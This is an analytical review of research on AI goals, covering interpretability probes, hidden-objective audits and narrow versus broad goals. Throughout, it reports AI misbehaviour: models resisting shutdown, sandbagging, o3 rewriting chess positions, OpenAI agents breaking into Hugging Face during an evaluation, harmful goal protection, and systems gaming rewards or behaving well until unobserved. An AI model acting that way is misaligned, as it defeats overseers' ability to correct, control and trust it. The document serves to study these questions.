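Offering a model an outcome it preferred made no reliable difference to its writing in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Urging the model to do its best improved the writing in 25 of the 28, so the models could write better and the judges could detect the improvement. Bigger gaps in utility didn't help, and models wrote no better to save a thousand lives than when nothing was at stake. Letting them reason before writing essays also made no difference.

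Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a model's coherent choices are not evidence that the preferences behind them motivate it in other contexts. The result is convincing for this kind of writing, although they didn't test the most capable models of 2026. One weakness is that the models may not have believed the sponsor would fund anything, in which case even a strong desire would have given them no reason to try harder. The harmful outcomes did lower the quality of the writing, so the models were not ignoring that part of the prompt. But training against harmful requests could have produced this effect even if the models didn't believe in the funding.

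Stated preferences predict some other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman mention a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Preferences may carry over best to tasks that resemble giving an opinion.

### The same conflict in different formats

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, kept a choice the same and varied how they presented it. They gave one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, its goal in the prompt, so their results concern how a model treats an assigned goal, which may differ from any goal it learned in training. They combined 14 goals with 18 harms to produce 252 conflicts in which the model could keep its goal only by causing harm.

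In the simplest format, the model answered with the label of one of two options. A language model gives every possible next word-piece a score, and if $d$ is the score of the harmful option's label minus that of the other, the probability of the harmful choice is

$$P(\text{harm}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

The model's choices depended on the goals and harms involved. Jaipersaud and Creager had separately asked it which goals would be worse to lose and which harms were more severe. These two rankings alone predicted 56 per cent of the variation in $d$ across held-out conflicts.

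They then put 94 of the conflicts into short fictional scenarios. For a conflict with a score difference of $d$ in the simple format, the difference in the scenario was on average about $-7.53 + 1.10\,d$. When $d = 5$, the model would choose harm 99 per cent of the time in the simple format. In the scenario, the difference falls to about $-2.03$ and the probability of harm to 12 per cent, so the model usually makes the opposite choice even though the goal and the harm are the same. Still, the conflicts ranked fairly similarly in the two formats by how likely the model was to choose harm, with a rank correlation of 0.69.

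The response format also mattered. The last three formats below gave the model a simulated mailbox and tools for acting on what it read.

| Format | Harmful action |
|---|---|
| Scenario, answer with a label | 37.5% |
| Scenario, describe the next action in a sentence | 47.8% |
| Scenario, act through a tool | 73.8% |
| Mailbox, prompt states the facts and the harmful option | 45.3% |
| Mailbox, relevant messages open, model must work out what to do | 25.4% |
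| Mailbox, model must also find the messages | 2.8% |

The last figure is low largely because in 84 per cent of those runs the model neither caused the harm nor refused to. In the runs where it did one or the other, it caused the harm nearly one time in five. The jump from a sentence to a tool occurred because the harmful share of the model's decisions rose from 52 to 85 per cent, although it reached a decision slightly less often with a tool. The scenario was the same in both cases.

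Jaipersaud and Creager also tested whether a choice carries over into action. The model first picked an option and then had to call a tool, and the two nearly always agreed. In some runs, the experimenters wrote the first answer themselves. The model then took the harmful action about 98 per cent of the time after an inserted harmful answer and about 3 per cent of the time after an inserted refusal. These rates barely depended on which option the model had favoured. Jaipersaud and Creager take the agreement between choice and action to mean that a preference read from a single token extends to longer responses. But if the model had a firm preference, we would expect it to resist an answer it would not have given. A simpler explanation is that it acts in line with whatever answer is already in the conversation.

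### When beliefs and goals are both unknown

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda explain why results like these are hard to interpret. We can usually infer a system's goals, beliefs or actions if we know the other two. For example, we know that a hungry dog wants food, so if it ignores a full bowl, it probably hasn't noticed the food. With a language model we see only the actions, and every action fits many combinations of beliefs and goals, so we can't infer the model's beliefs without some independent knowledge of its goals.

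One of their examples comes from a collection of prompts for testing honesty. The prompt told Gemini 2.5 Pro that it was guarding a secret facility and gave it a motive for hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini told the President that everything was secure. It may have wanted to deceive him if it believed the scenario, or only to write a convincing scene if it took the prompt for a writing exercise. The reply described the guard's posture and the adrenaline in his veins, which suggests that Gemini took it for a writing exercise.

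Smith and colleagues tested whether Gemini believed what it said about itself by telling it that it could stop roleplaying. After prompts like the one about the guard, it nearly always went back to calling itself Gemini. But when the prompt had just said that it was Qwen, another company's model, it was very hard to persuade otherwise. The researchers concluded that this prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself rather than made it lie.

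The method that worked for the coin is harder to apply to language models. Moving the coin changes only the game, but changing a prompt may also change which facts the model assumes, whether it treats the task as fiction, and how it interprets the user's request. If the model then chooses differently, an experimenter cannot tell from the choice alone which of these changed. Smith and colleagues expect agents with tools to be somewhat easier to study than chatbots, because an agent's actions can contradict its statements.

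They also accept that some questions about content may have no answer. When someone says she left her keycard at home, there may be no deeper fact about whether she believes, more specifically, that it is in the bedroom, in a coat pocket or on a flat surface. Her belief is still definite enough for us to predict that she won't look for the card at the office.

### A warning from research on apes

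*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers are too quick to choose the most dramatic explanation of a behaviour. It compares research on whether AI systems scheme with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan, but researchers collected such anecdotes without asking how often apt combinations would turn up by chance.

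The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped to show that his chimpanzee, Nim, could learn language. When he recorded Nim's sessions and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs and consisted of repeated requests for an orange. It fitted well with the simple hypothesis that Nim had learned that he would get the treat if he kept signing.

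Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute see the same gap in several AI experiments. In one, models received an instruction to shut down while working through mathematics problems, and they sometimes overwrote the shutdown command. This might show a goal of staying switched on, or it might show how models respond to conflicting instructions. To find out which, Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing a harmless conflict, such as telling a model to recommend one dessert while informing it that another is better. If models waver just as much over desserts, the shutdown result is no evidence of a wish to survive.

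The same reasoning applies to a study of *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. The models gave wrong answers after the experimenters told them to, so instruction-following is enough to explain their behaviour. Summerfield and colleagues do accept some alarming results. When researchers set OpenAI's o3 to play chess against Stockfish, it tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 per cent of games, which is hard to dismiss as a mistake.

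They also compare a language model to an actor. An actor can improvise a convincing gangster without wanting to hurt anyone, and the performance doesn't predict how he will behave at home. This is a good reason not to infer a lasting goal from one scenario. But if a model has access to a real email account, a blackmail message it sends does the same damage whether or not the model is playing a part.

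### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

Some of the evidence comes from a real incident rather than a fictional scenario. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents and published its findings that August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

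METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers to the evaluation. The break-in alone, in which about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part, could not have settled this, because either motive would lead to it. Investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. These records are useful evidence, but Smith and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its decision.

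METR's reading also doesn't settle why an agent would want to understand a scorer. It might want a high score, it might want to find out what the task requires, or training might have rewarded it for investigating scorers. In a sealed simulation, researchers could give agents a full description of the scorer at the start. Agents that only wanted to understand it would then have no reason to break in, while agents that wanted a high score might still try to get the answers.

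### What dependence on framing shows

A model that changes its choice when the wording or format changes might still have a single goal that nobody has identified. The coin-game agent collects coins in some levels and runs past them in others, which looks erratic if its goal is to collect coins but fits well with the goal "run right". Experimenters who see a language model behaving erratically may likewise be testing the wrong candidate goal. Explaining Qwen's results this way would require that the format changed the model's beliefs. Perhaps a fictional scenario made the harm seem more vivid, or a tool call made the exercise seem more like a game. Researchers could check this by asking the model how it understood each version, although its answers would depend on framing too.

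Alternatively, a model could have many local goals, each confined to certain contexts. Goldstein and Levinstein suggested something similar, that each conversation might create a separate agent. This fits the finding that models rank outcomes consistently but do nothing to bring about the ones they prefer when writing an essay. It fits Qwen less well, because if each format triggered an unrelated goal, we would not expect the conflicts to keep the same order when a bare choice is turned into a story. Since the scores shift by a nearly constant amount, it seems more likely that Qwen weighs goals against harms in the same way across formats, with a threshold for causing harm that depends on the format.

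Variation across formats does not by itself show that Qwen has no determinate goal, but it makes a tie between two candidate goals more likely. We could describe Qwen as protecting its assigned goal but becoming cautious in stories, or as avoiding harm but becoming careless when given bare choices. If both descriptions predict the same answers in every format and nothing else about the model favours either, its goal is indeterminate between them. Other evidence, such as how the model produces its answers, might favour one. The same internal signal for the severity of a harm might drive its answers in all the formats, or each format might rely on a separate habit, and counting answers cannot distinguish these possibilities.

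## Evidence from inside the network

Engineers can record every number a network computes, change any of those numbers, and run the network again from the same starting point. Nobody can do this with a person or a chimpanzee. If two goals would lead to the same behaviour, engineers may still be able to tell which one a network is pursuing by examining how it produces that behaviour.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives another reason to look inside language models. We can find out how strongly a person believes something by offering her bets, because she wants to win the money. A language model can't collect its winnings, and it is unclear whether it would care about them. Zhou and Ackerman faced a similar problem when they offered models outcomes as prizes. Behavioural evidence about language models is therefore rather limited, but we have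 complete access to their internals.

### Reading and editing a network's activity

When a network processes an input, each of its units outputs a number, called an *activation*. After training, the weights stay the same, but the activations depend on the input. Most networks have their units in layers, and each layer processes the output of the one before.

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen piece of information from these activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives each possible answer $k$ a score

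$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

where $g$ is a list of activations and $w_k$ is a list of weights that the probe has learned for that answer. Suppose the engineers record two activations in the red-door robot while it faces a red crate, and find $g = (0.9, 0.2)$. If the probe has learned the weights $(2, -1)$ for "red" and $(-1, 1)$ for "not red", the scores are 1.6 and −0.7, so it answers "red".

A probe that gives correct answers on new examples shows that the activations carry the information, but not that the network uses it. The camera image contains the door's shape, and traces of that shape may survive into later layers even if only colour affects the wheels. A powerful probe might also compute the answer from information that the network never processes further. Researchers can check for this by training a second probe on the network's input and comparing the two.

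*Activation patching* tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers run the network on two inputs, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. The engineers could record the robot's activations in front of a red crate, then point it at a bare wall and paste in the activations that carry "red". If it drives up to the wall, those activations help steer it. If pasting in the activations for a door's shape has no effect, the robot probably detects doors without pursuing them. Together, these results would favour "any red thing" over "this door", even if the engineers never built a blue door.

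### A mouse that follows a planted signal

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of the simulated mice that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During this mouse's training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse goes to it in some mazes and heads for the corner in others.

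The researchers first looked for a pattern in the mouse's choices in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner fork. Always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese was right 71.4 per cent of the time. A prediction based on three distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time: the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped to predict the mouse's choice even after allowing for the number of steps, although only the steps determine how soon the mouse could get there. The mouse seems to be drawn more strongly to cheese that looks close.

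A layer about halfway through the network has 128 *channels*, each a grid of activations laid out like the maze. In 11 of them, the activity marked the location of the cheese. When the researchers replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes, compared with 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the mouse mainly, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

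Mini and colleagues then edited the channels by hand. Raising a single activation, out of 32,768 in that layer, often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze. They measured this effect as the geometric mean of the probabilities of each move on the direct route to a chosen square. In one set of mazes, the average over all squares was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Real cheese attracted the mouse even more strongly, which suggests that the network also tracks cheese in ways the researchers didn't find. Edits also worked less well for squares far from the mouse's usual route to the corner.

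These edits may have left the mouse still wanting cheese but wrong about where it was, rather than writing a new target into the goal slot that Belrose and Pope think networks lack. A further experiment supports this reading. The researchers recorded the network's activity in the same maze with and without cheese, and took the difference. When they subtracted this difference from the network's activity, the mouse often behaved just as if they had hidden the cheese. Adding the difference did not make the mouse any keener to reach the cheese. This makes sense if the difference encodes the sight of cheese, since the mouse could already see it. If the difference encoded how much the mouse wanted cheese, we would expect adding it to have some effect.

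The researchers computed a similar difference for the top-right corner, and adding that one did draw the mouse more strongly to the corner. When they subtracted the first difference and added the second in the same run, they got both effects. The mouse's attraction to the corner and its attraction to cheese therefore seem to be at least partly separate. This suggests that the mouse has both goals and that its surroundings determine which one prevails, though someone who had watched only a few mazes might have argued about which was its real goal.

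### Plans for pushing boxes

The mouse experiments show what attracts the network but provide little evidence about whether it considers its options before moving. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small board with walls. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so it helps to think ahead. The network is *model-free*, meaning its designers gave it no component for predicting the effects of its actions.

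The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, whether and from which direction the agent would next step onto it, and whether and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. They took the correct answers from what the agent later did. Each probe had just 160 weights and used only the 32 activations at the matching position in one layer. These probes did far better than probes that received the board itself, so the network had evidently already done most of the computation needed for the predictions.

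The decoded answers, drawn as arrows on the board, form connected routes from boxes to targets. In the researchers' examples, the agent extended some routes forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and switched to a longer route after the first turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the decoded plans became more accurate as it kept computing.

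Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short and a long solution. The agent normally chooses the short one. To change its plan, they added the probe's own weights to the network's activations:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

They added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. For comparison, they tried the weights of untrained, random probes. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route.

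| What the edit targets | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The agent's own route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| A box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

This is good evidence that the decoded routes guide the agent. The agent also formed plans in unfamiliar levels, such as ones with extra boxes or with walls that appeared and disappeared, which would be surprising if it had only memorized responses.

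Bush and colleagues found something that closely resembles the search that Hubinger and colleagues require of an optimizer, but they probed for routes, not for an explicit objective. The routes end at the targets, and the agent partly works backwards from there, which gives us reason to say it aims to get boxes onto targets. But an agent that pursued reward, and had learned that filling targets brings reward, might plan the same routes.

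### A language model's map of a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* applies similar methods to GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. The researchers gave the model a text grid with symbols for the walls, the model's position and the square it had to reach, marked G. The prompt told the model to reach G in as few steps as possible, and it chose one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from completely open to maze-like.

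The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Its results did not change significantly when the researchers reflected or rotated the grids, or swapped the starting point with G. This rules out one kind of rival goal, because a model that was trying to move north or reach a particular corner would have done much worse on some of these versions.

In other tests, a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key and reached G in every run. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. In another version, one of two equally short routes to G had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs and reached G in 71.4 per cent, compared with 75.5 per cent on the same grids without a key.

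The researchers suggest that the model learned during training to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, because it explained in some detail how to use keys to open doors. In either case, "reach G" leaves out part of what influenced the model.

#### Decoding the map

To find out what the model represented, the researchers recorded its activations at the end of the prompt, just before it began to reason. They trained probes to predict what a square contained from these activations and the square's coordinates. A nonlinear probe, itself a small neural network, did best on 11-by-11 grids, where it identified 75.7 per cent of squares correctly. A linear probe identified 39.1 per cent on the same grids.

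The researchers conclude that the model encodes the map nonlinearly. The nonlinear probe did not take the grid as input, so its information about the layout must have come from the model's activity. But a more powerful probe can do more of the processing itself, so its success is weaker evidence that the model has the map in a form it can use.

The probe rarely missed G, but it often labelled neighbouring squares as G too, which blurred the decoded maps. Even so, the single most likely position was on average less than two steps from the true one, even on the largest grids. After the model had reasoned, overall accuracy in decoding the map fell from about 75 to 60 per cent, while accuracy in decoding the model's next move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 per cent, where random guessing would give 25 per cent. The model may therefore shift from representing where things are to representing what to do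 next.

#### Judging the model by its own map

Some of the model's mistakes might be sensible moves on an inaccurate map, just as a person who misremembers a café's address walks to the wrong café but still wants to get to the right one. The researchers worked out the best moves on the decoded map and on the real grid, and compared both with the model's moves.

| Grid size | Moves that were optimal on the real grid | Moves that were optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes that were optimal on the decoded map |
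|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| Average | 86.9% | 82.5% | 57.9% |

The last column suggests that more than half of the model's mistakes came from an inaccurate map, not from lacking the goal of reaching G. Measures like MEG can't distinguish these two causes.

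However, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the decoded map at every size. Of the moves that looked wrong on the decoded map, 61 to 87 per cent were right on the real grid, depending on its size. The model must therefore encode more information about the grid than the probe recovers. The researchers attribute the gap to reducing a blurred map to one position each for the agent and G. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps accounted for more of the model's moves than the real grid did. Some of this improvement is automatic, because any move is more likely to be optimal for at least one of ten candidates than for a single one. The 57.9 per cent figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the mistakes would have fitted a randomly blurred map.

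The researchers also tried patching, which replaces the model's activity on one input with its activity on another. They used pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or of G, so that no move was optimal on both. Patching any one of three layers never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Patching all layers at once did change the move, but only at the text describing the grid or just before the answer. In control pairs that called for the same move, patching left the move unchanged all 144 times.

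The researchers infer that the relevant information is spread across many layers. This may be right, but replacing every layer's activity at the text describing the grid is very close to showing the model the other grid. It would be surprising if that had no effect, and we learn little from the effect about how the model represents what it is trying to reach. The Sokoban researchers could use what their probes found to steer the agent, but nobody has yet shown that GPT-OSS-20B uses the map that the probe decodes to navigate.

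The researchers also assigned the goal in the prompt, so the experiment can't identify any goal the model may have learned in training. The probe may not even have detected the assigned goal, because a model that had only read the grid carefully would also encode the position of G. The researchers could test this by telling the model to avoid G and go to another letter. If the probe still picked out G, it would be detecting that letter's position regardless of the model's goal.

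### Trying to read the task from the weights

Rajcic and Søgaard looked for a general sign of a goal in the weights of many networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, then used linear and nonlinear classifiers to predict from the raw weights which task each network had learned. With enough networks to make the result reliable, the classifiers did no better than chance.

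The researchers' explanation is that the same goal can be realized very differently in different systems, or even within one system. For example, two mice may both pursue cheese although their brains produce that behavior in quite different ways. The researchers accept that the limitations of their classifiers may partly explain the result, but they think the deeper reason is that networks do not encode goals directly.

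The information may still be in the weights. They determine everything a network does, so running it on examples of both tasks would usually show which one it had learned. The task is harder to identify from the weights alone because equivalent networks can have very different weights. If a hidden layer has ten units, reordering them along with their connections doesn't change what the network computes. That gives $10!$, or 3,628,800, sets of weights for the same function. A classifier trained on 1,000 sets of weights has little chance of discovering that they are equivalent unless someone builds this fact into it.

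The weights may also be the wrong place to look for goals. Shea (2023), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, holds that the representations that explain how a deep network performs its task are patterns of activity spread over many units. Mini and colleagues and Bush and colleagues studied such patterns in one network at a time, and both groups found something they could use to change the network's behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard's result is therefore a good reason to doubt that anyone will build a universal goal detector that reads raw weights, but a much weaker reason to doubt that researchers can find out what a particular network is pursuing.

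Rajcic and Søgaard also raise the possibility that a system can pursue a goal without representing it. They cite El-Gaby and colleagues, who found brain activity in mice that tracked the animals' progress through a task. On Rajcic and Søgaard's reading, the mice did not need an explicit representation of the goal to reach it. If the robot worked this way, a probe might show that it was three-quarters of the way through its run without finding a representation of the door.

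### Audits of models with implanted goals

In most of these experiments, the researchers already had a good idea of what they were looking for. A harder test is to look for a goal without knowing what it is. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes such a test on a model that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had trained to have a hidden objective.

*AuditBench* (2026) extends the idea to 56 language models, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, opposition to AI regulation or secret geopolitical loyalties. An AI agent questions each model over several turns, using tools that range from special prompts to methods for examining the model's internal activity, and then predicts its hidden behaviour.

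Most of the tools, including those that examine internals, helped with models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents. These models were also the easiest to audit. But tools that could produce accurate hypotheses did not always help, because the investigator did not necessarily use them well. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap. Investigators therefore have to recognize the significance of evidence inside a model as well as find it.

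Audits of this kind check an investigator's answer against the behaviour that the researchers meant to implant, but that behaviour may be specified too loosely to settle the question about content. Suppose researchers train a model to argue against AI regulation whenever the subject comes up. An investigator who reports that the model opposes AI regulation has given the expected answer. But the model may have learned to oppose the regulation of any technology, or to take whichever side its developers seem to favour. As with the robot rewarded for reaching the door, what the model learned may differ from what its trainers meant to implant.

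### The label on a probe

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers sets out what a full account of a system's goals would require. He argues for interpreting AI systems in terms of *propositional attitudes*, such as believing that the door is open or wanting it to be. One aim is *thought logging*, or keeping a running record of these attitudes.

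A thought log requires a theory as well as good measurements. Chalmers uses the word *psychosemantics* for a theory of which physical conditions give a system its attitudes and what determines their contents. With a complete theory of this kind, and full knowledge of a system's computations and the relevant facts about its environment, we should be able to work out its attitudes. He thinks partial theories, covering certain systems or attitudes, are probably achievable, and that research on the insides of networks could help develop them.

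The engineers already have all the measurements of the robot they could want, but no agreed theory of content. A thought log based on Neander's theory could list a different goal for the robot than one based on Millikan's.

Herrmann and Levinstein ask a more modest question about beliefs, namely whether a language model internally marks sentences as true or false and uses these marks to produce its output. They reject the argument that a model can't track truth because it was trained only to predict text. Tracking truth could improve its predictions, just as evolution selected people for reproduction and they can still track the truth about many things.

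In "Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs", Herrmann and Levinstein warn that a probe can separate true sentences from false ones by picking up some other property that differs between the two sets. They propose that a representation must meet four standards to count as belief-like, each a matter of degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Three of these standards have fairly natural counterparts for goals. A goal-like representation should fit sensibly with the system's other goals, play the same role in different situations, and affect what the system does. Researchers could apply the second standard to Qwen, whose willingness to cause harm depended on the format of the question. If editing one internal signal for the severity of a harm shifted its choices in every format, we would have some reason to think the same concern influenced all of them. Accuracy is harder to carry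 over. A belief is accurate if it matches the world, but a robot that wants to be at the door isn't mistaken just because it isn't there yet.

This difference makes it harder to choose labels for a goal probe. Researchers can label sentences for a belief probe by checking whether they are true, but to label examples for a goal probe they must already know the network's goal. Suppose the engineers record the robot's activity in its training corridor, apply their own label "goal reached" to each arrival, and find a direction in the activity that predicts this label perfectly. That direction might represent redness, the shape of a door or the north end of the corridor. Because the probe is also a trained classifier, the engineers have the same problem with it that they had with the robot.

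The engineers can make progress by varying the probe's examples, as they varied the robot's corridor. They can also test a label by intervening on the network. When Bush and colleagues added the "never" weights along a route, the agent went another way, as the label predicted. This is much better evidence than a high score on recorded examples. But the labels "there is a wall here" or "it would be bad to go here" might have predicted the same detour. Interventions rule out labels that don't match a signal's role in the network, but more than one label may still match it.

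### Which ambiguities internals can remove

Evidence from inside the network is most useful when the candidate goals depend on different information. A robot that pursues the north end of the corridor must track its position, perhaps by counting the turns of its wheels, while a robot that pursues red things must respond to colour. The engineers can look for both signals and patch each separately. If only the colour signal affects the wheels, red is a much better candidate than north. If both do, the robot resembles the mouse that was drawn to both the cheese and the corner, and "red or north?" was a misleading question. The same method could distinguish red things from doors if the network processes colour and shape differently enough for the engineers to separate them.

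Examining a network's internals can also help rule out some of the degenerate explanations in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. For example, a robot that compares routes before choosing one is not driving north by reflex. But suppose the engineers find a number that rises as the robot's planned route gets closer to the door, and a part of the network that selects the route with the highest number. The same wiring would fit a robot that picks the route it likes most or one that picks the route it hates most. The engineers still need a normative assumption to choose between these descriptions.

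The contrast between a red surface and a red camera image is harder still, because the robot has access to the surface only through the image. When the red filter stops the robot, the network may be in the same state as at the door. If so, no probe can distinguish the two cases and no patch can affect one but not the other. The cheese in the simulated maze raises the same question, since the network receives only a picture of the maze. Its cheese-tracking channels could represent the cheese or a patch of coloured pixels.

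A more sophisticated robot could give the engineers evidence about what it pursues. It might correct for tinted light, or remember where the door was and keep driving towards it after someone covered the camera. The engineers might then find an internal signal that stayed the same while the image changed and kept steering the robot when there was no image. This would be a good reason to say that the robot pursues the door and not the sight of it. Bergman gives the same kind of reason for thinking that a state becomes more determinate as a system forms and uses it in more varied ways.

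Even this robot might not distinguish its own door from a perfect copy. If the engineers swapped the doors overnight, every activation the next morning could be the same as with the original. Rajcic and Søgaard make the general point that a goal need not be wholly inside the system that has it. In their example, a mouse may be searching for cheese even though it is only aware of looking for something yellow. If the robot's goal is about one particular door, something outside the network must help make it so, perhaps the fact that the robot earned its rewards at that door. The engineers would find that fact in their training records, but they would need a theory such as Papineau's or Millikan's to conclude that it matters.

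## What remains of the idea of a narrow goal

People who call a system's goal narrow usually hope that a system with one small concern has no reason to interfere with anything else. They expect, for example, that a network whose only goal is to win a board game would have no use for anyone's money or electricity. They are inferring limited reach, the range of situations in which the goal drives behaviour, from referential narrowness, a limit on what the goal is about. This inference works only if there is a fact about what the goal refers to and that fact limits what the system does.

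### A network trained to win a board game

Suppose an operator trains a network to play a board game. A program stores the position and accepts only legal moves. When a game ends, a display shows the winner and the operator's software records the result in a file. The training procedure reads this file and gives the network a reward of 1 for each win.

The network's goal could be a winning position, a win on the display or a win in the records. Everything works properly during training, so the three always occur together.

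| Candidate goal | What could achieve it besides good play | What could get in its way |
|---|---|---|
| A winning position on this board | Changing the stored position | A power cut, or someone who stops the game |
| A win shown on the display | Changing the software that draws the display | A broken screen |
| A win in the operator's records | Editing the file, or deceiving the operator | Anyone who can correct or delete the file, for as long as it exists |

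All three goals are about something small (a position, a picture or a line in a file), but they differ in how much of the world can affect them. Once the network has reached a winning position, nobody can change the fact that it did. But someone could change the records years later, so a network that wanted its win to stay on record would have a reason to care about backups, auditors and the operator's successors.

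Even a goal about the board gives a system some reason to look beyond legal moves. In chess games against Stockfish, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position, which would satisfy a goal about positions if it worked. Only a goal of winning by legal moves would exclude this. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, uses chess and Go agents as examples of systems that earn reward by winning. That is the natural way to describe them, but the network in our example earns its reward through an entry in a file.

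### From broad goals to dangerous ones

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann argue that advanced AI systems will probably learn some *broadly scoped* goals, meaning goals that apply to long timeframes, large scales, wide ranges of tasks or unprecedented situations. On this definition, a goal can be broad because of what it is about, such as the next century, or because it keeps driving behaviour in unfamiliar tasks.

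They expect broad goals mainly because networks generalize. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a language model, to follow instructions in English, and it then followed instructions in French too. This suggests it had learned some representation of obedience that applied across languages. Broad goals may also be simpler to represent, since "follow instructions" has fewer restrictions than "follow instructions in English". In the board game, "win" may be simpler than "win on this board, by legal moves". Lewis's preference for natural contents helped exclude bizarre goals, but a preference for simple contents could also exclude the narrow goal the operator hopes for.

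Ngo and colleagues next argue that many goals give a system reasons to gain power, quoting the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Survival would help a coffee-fetching system only until it had fetched the coffee, whereas a broadly scoped goal would give it reasons to seek resources on a much larger scale. This supports the hope that narrow goals are safer, but it does not show that they are harmless.

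Ngo and colleagues also describe an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an agent is almost certain that it has achieved its goal but makes ever larger plans to become more certain. Suppose the board-game network already has a 99.9 per cent chance of winning. Interfering with the outside world can add at most 0.1 percentage points. If the network gives any weight to the costs of interfering, it will probably just play. If it cares only about the probability of winning, it has a reason to interfere even for that tiny gain, although its goal still refers to the same position on the same board.

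Training might even favour broad goals over narrow ones. Ngo and colleagues compare two systems with the same unwanted goal, one that plans only for the present and one that plans for the long term. The short-sighted system pursues the goal immediately and earns less reward, so training changes it. The far-sighted system behaves well during training so that its goal survives, and pursues the goal afterwards.

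In our example, a short-sighted system that wanted wins in the records might edit the file at once, and the operator could penalize it. A far-sighted one might play honestly until the operator stopped checking. Good behaviour in training would be evidence against the short-sighted goal but not the far-sighted one. A system could wait in this way only if it knew about its own training, and a network that sees only board positions does not.

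*Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap*, a review on the blog The Violet Hour, accepts that AI systems will have goals more general than their training tasks. The reviewer objects that Ngo, Chan and Mindermann do not show why these goals would be broad enough to threaten civilization. The three argue from the fact that people evolved to seek the approval of those around them and now sometimes seek it from the whole world. The reviewer replies that humans are a single example, and that we don't know exactly why many of us have such ambitions. An AI system trained to run a company might have large effects without wanting unlimited power, because "instrumental goals inherit their greediness from final goals". For example, someone who wants to be a good father needs money for his children, but not an endless supply.

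This is a good reason not to treat every goal that generalizes as a threat. But the father needs only limited resources because his goal is limited. To say the same about the network, we would have to know whether its goal is to win this game, to win as many games as possible, or to be as certain as possible of winning. Its play in training may be consistent with all three goals.

The reviewer also imagines a future in which many AI systems with local goals, such as running Walmart, gradually take over the economy. None of them starts with a broadly scoped goal, but together they leave people with a shrinking share of resources. If that is possible, showing that each system's goal is local would not show that the systems are safe together.

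### Telling the task from the reward

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an idealized agent that learns about its goal from its observations. When people send it a large reward, they mean that something about the world is satisfactory. The agent has to work out what that is, and may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them. Cohen and colleagues say that "no observation can refute that".

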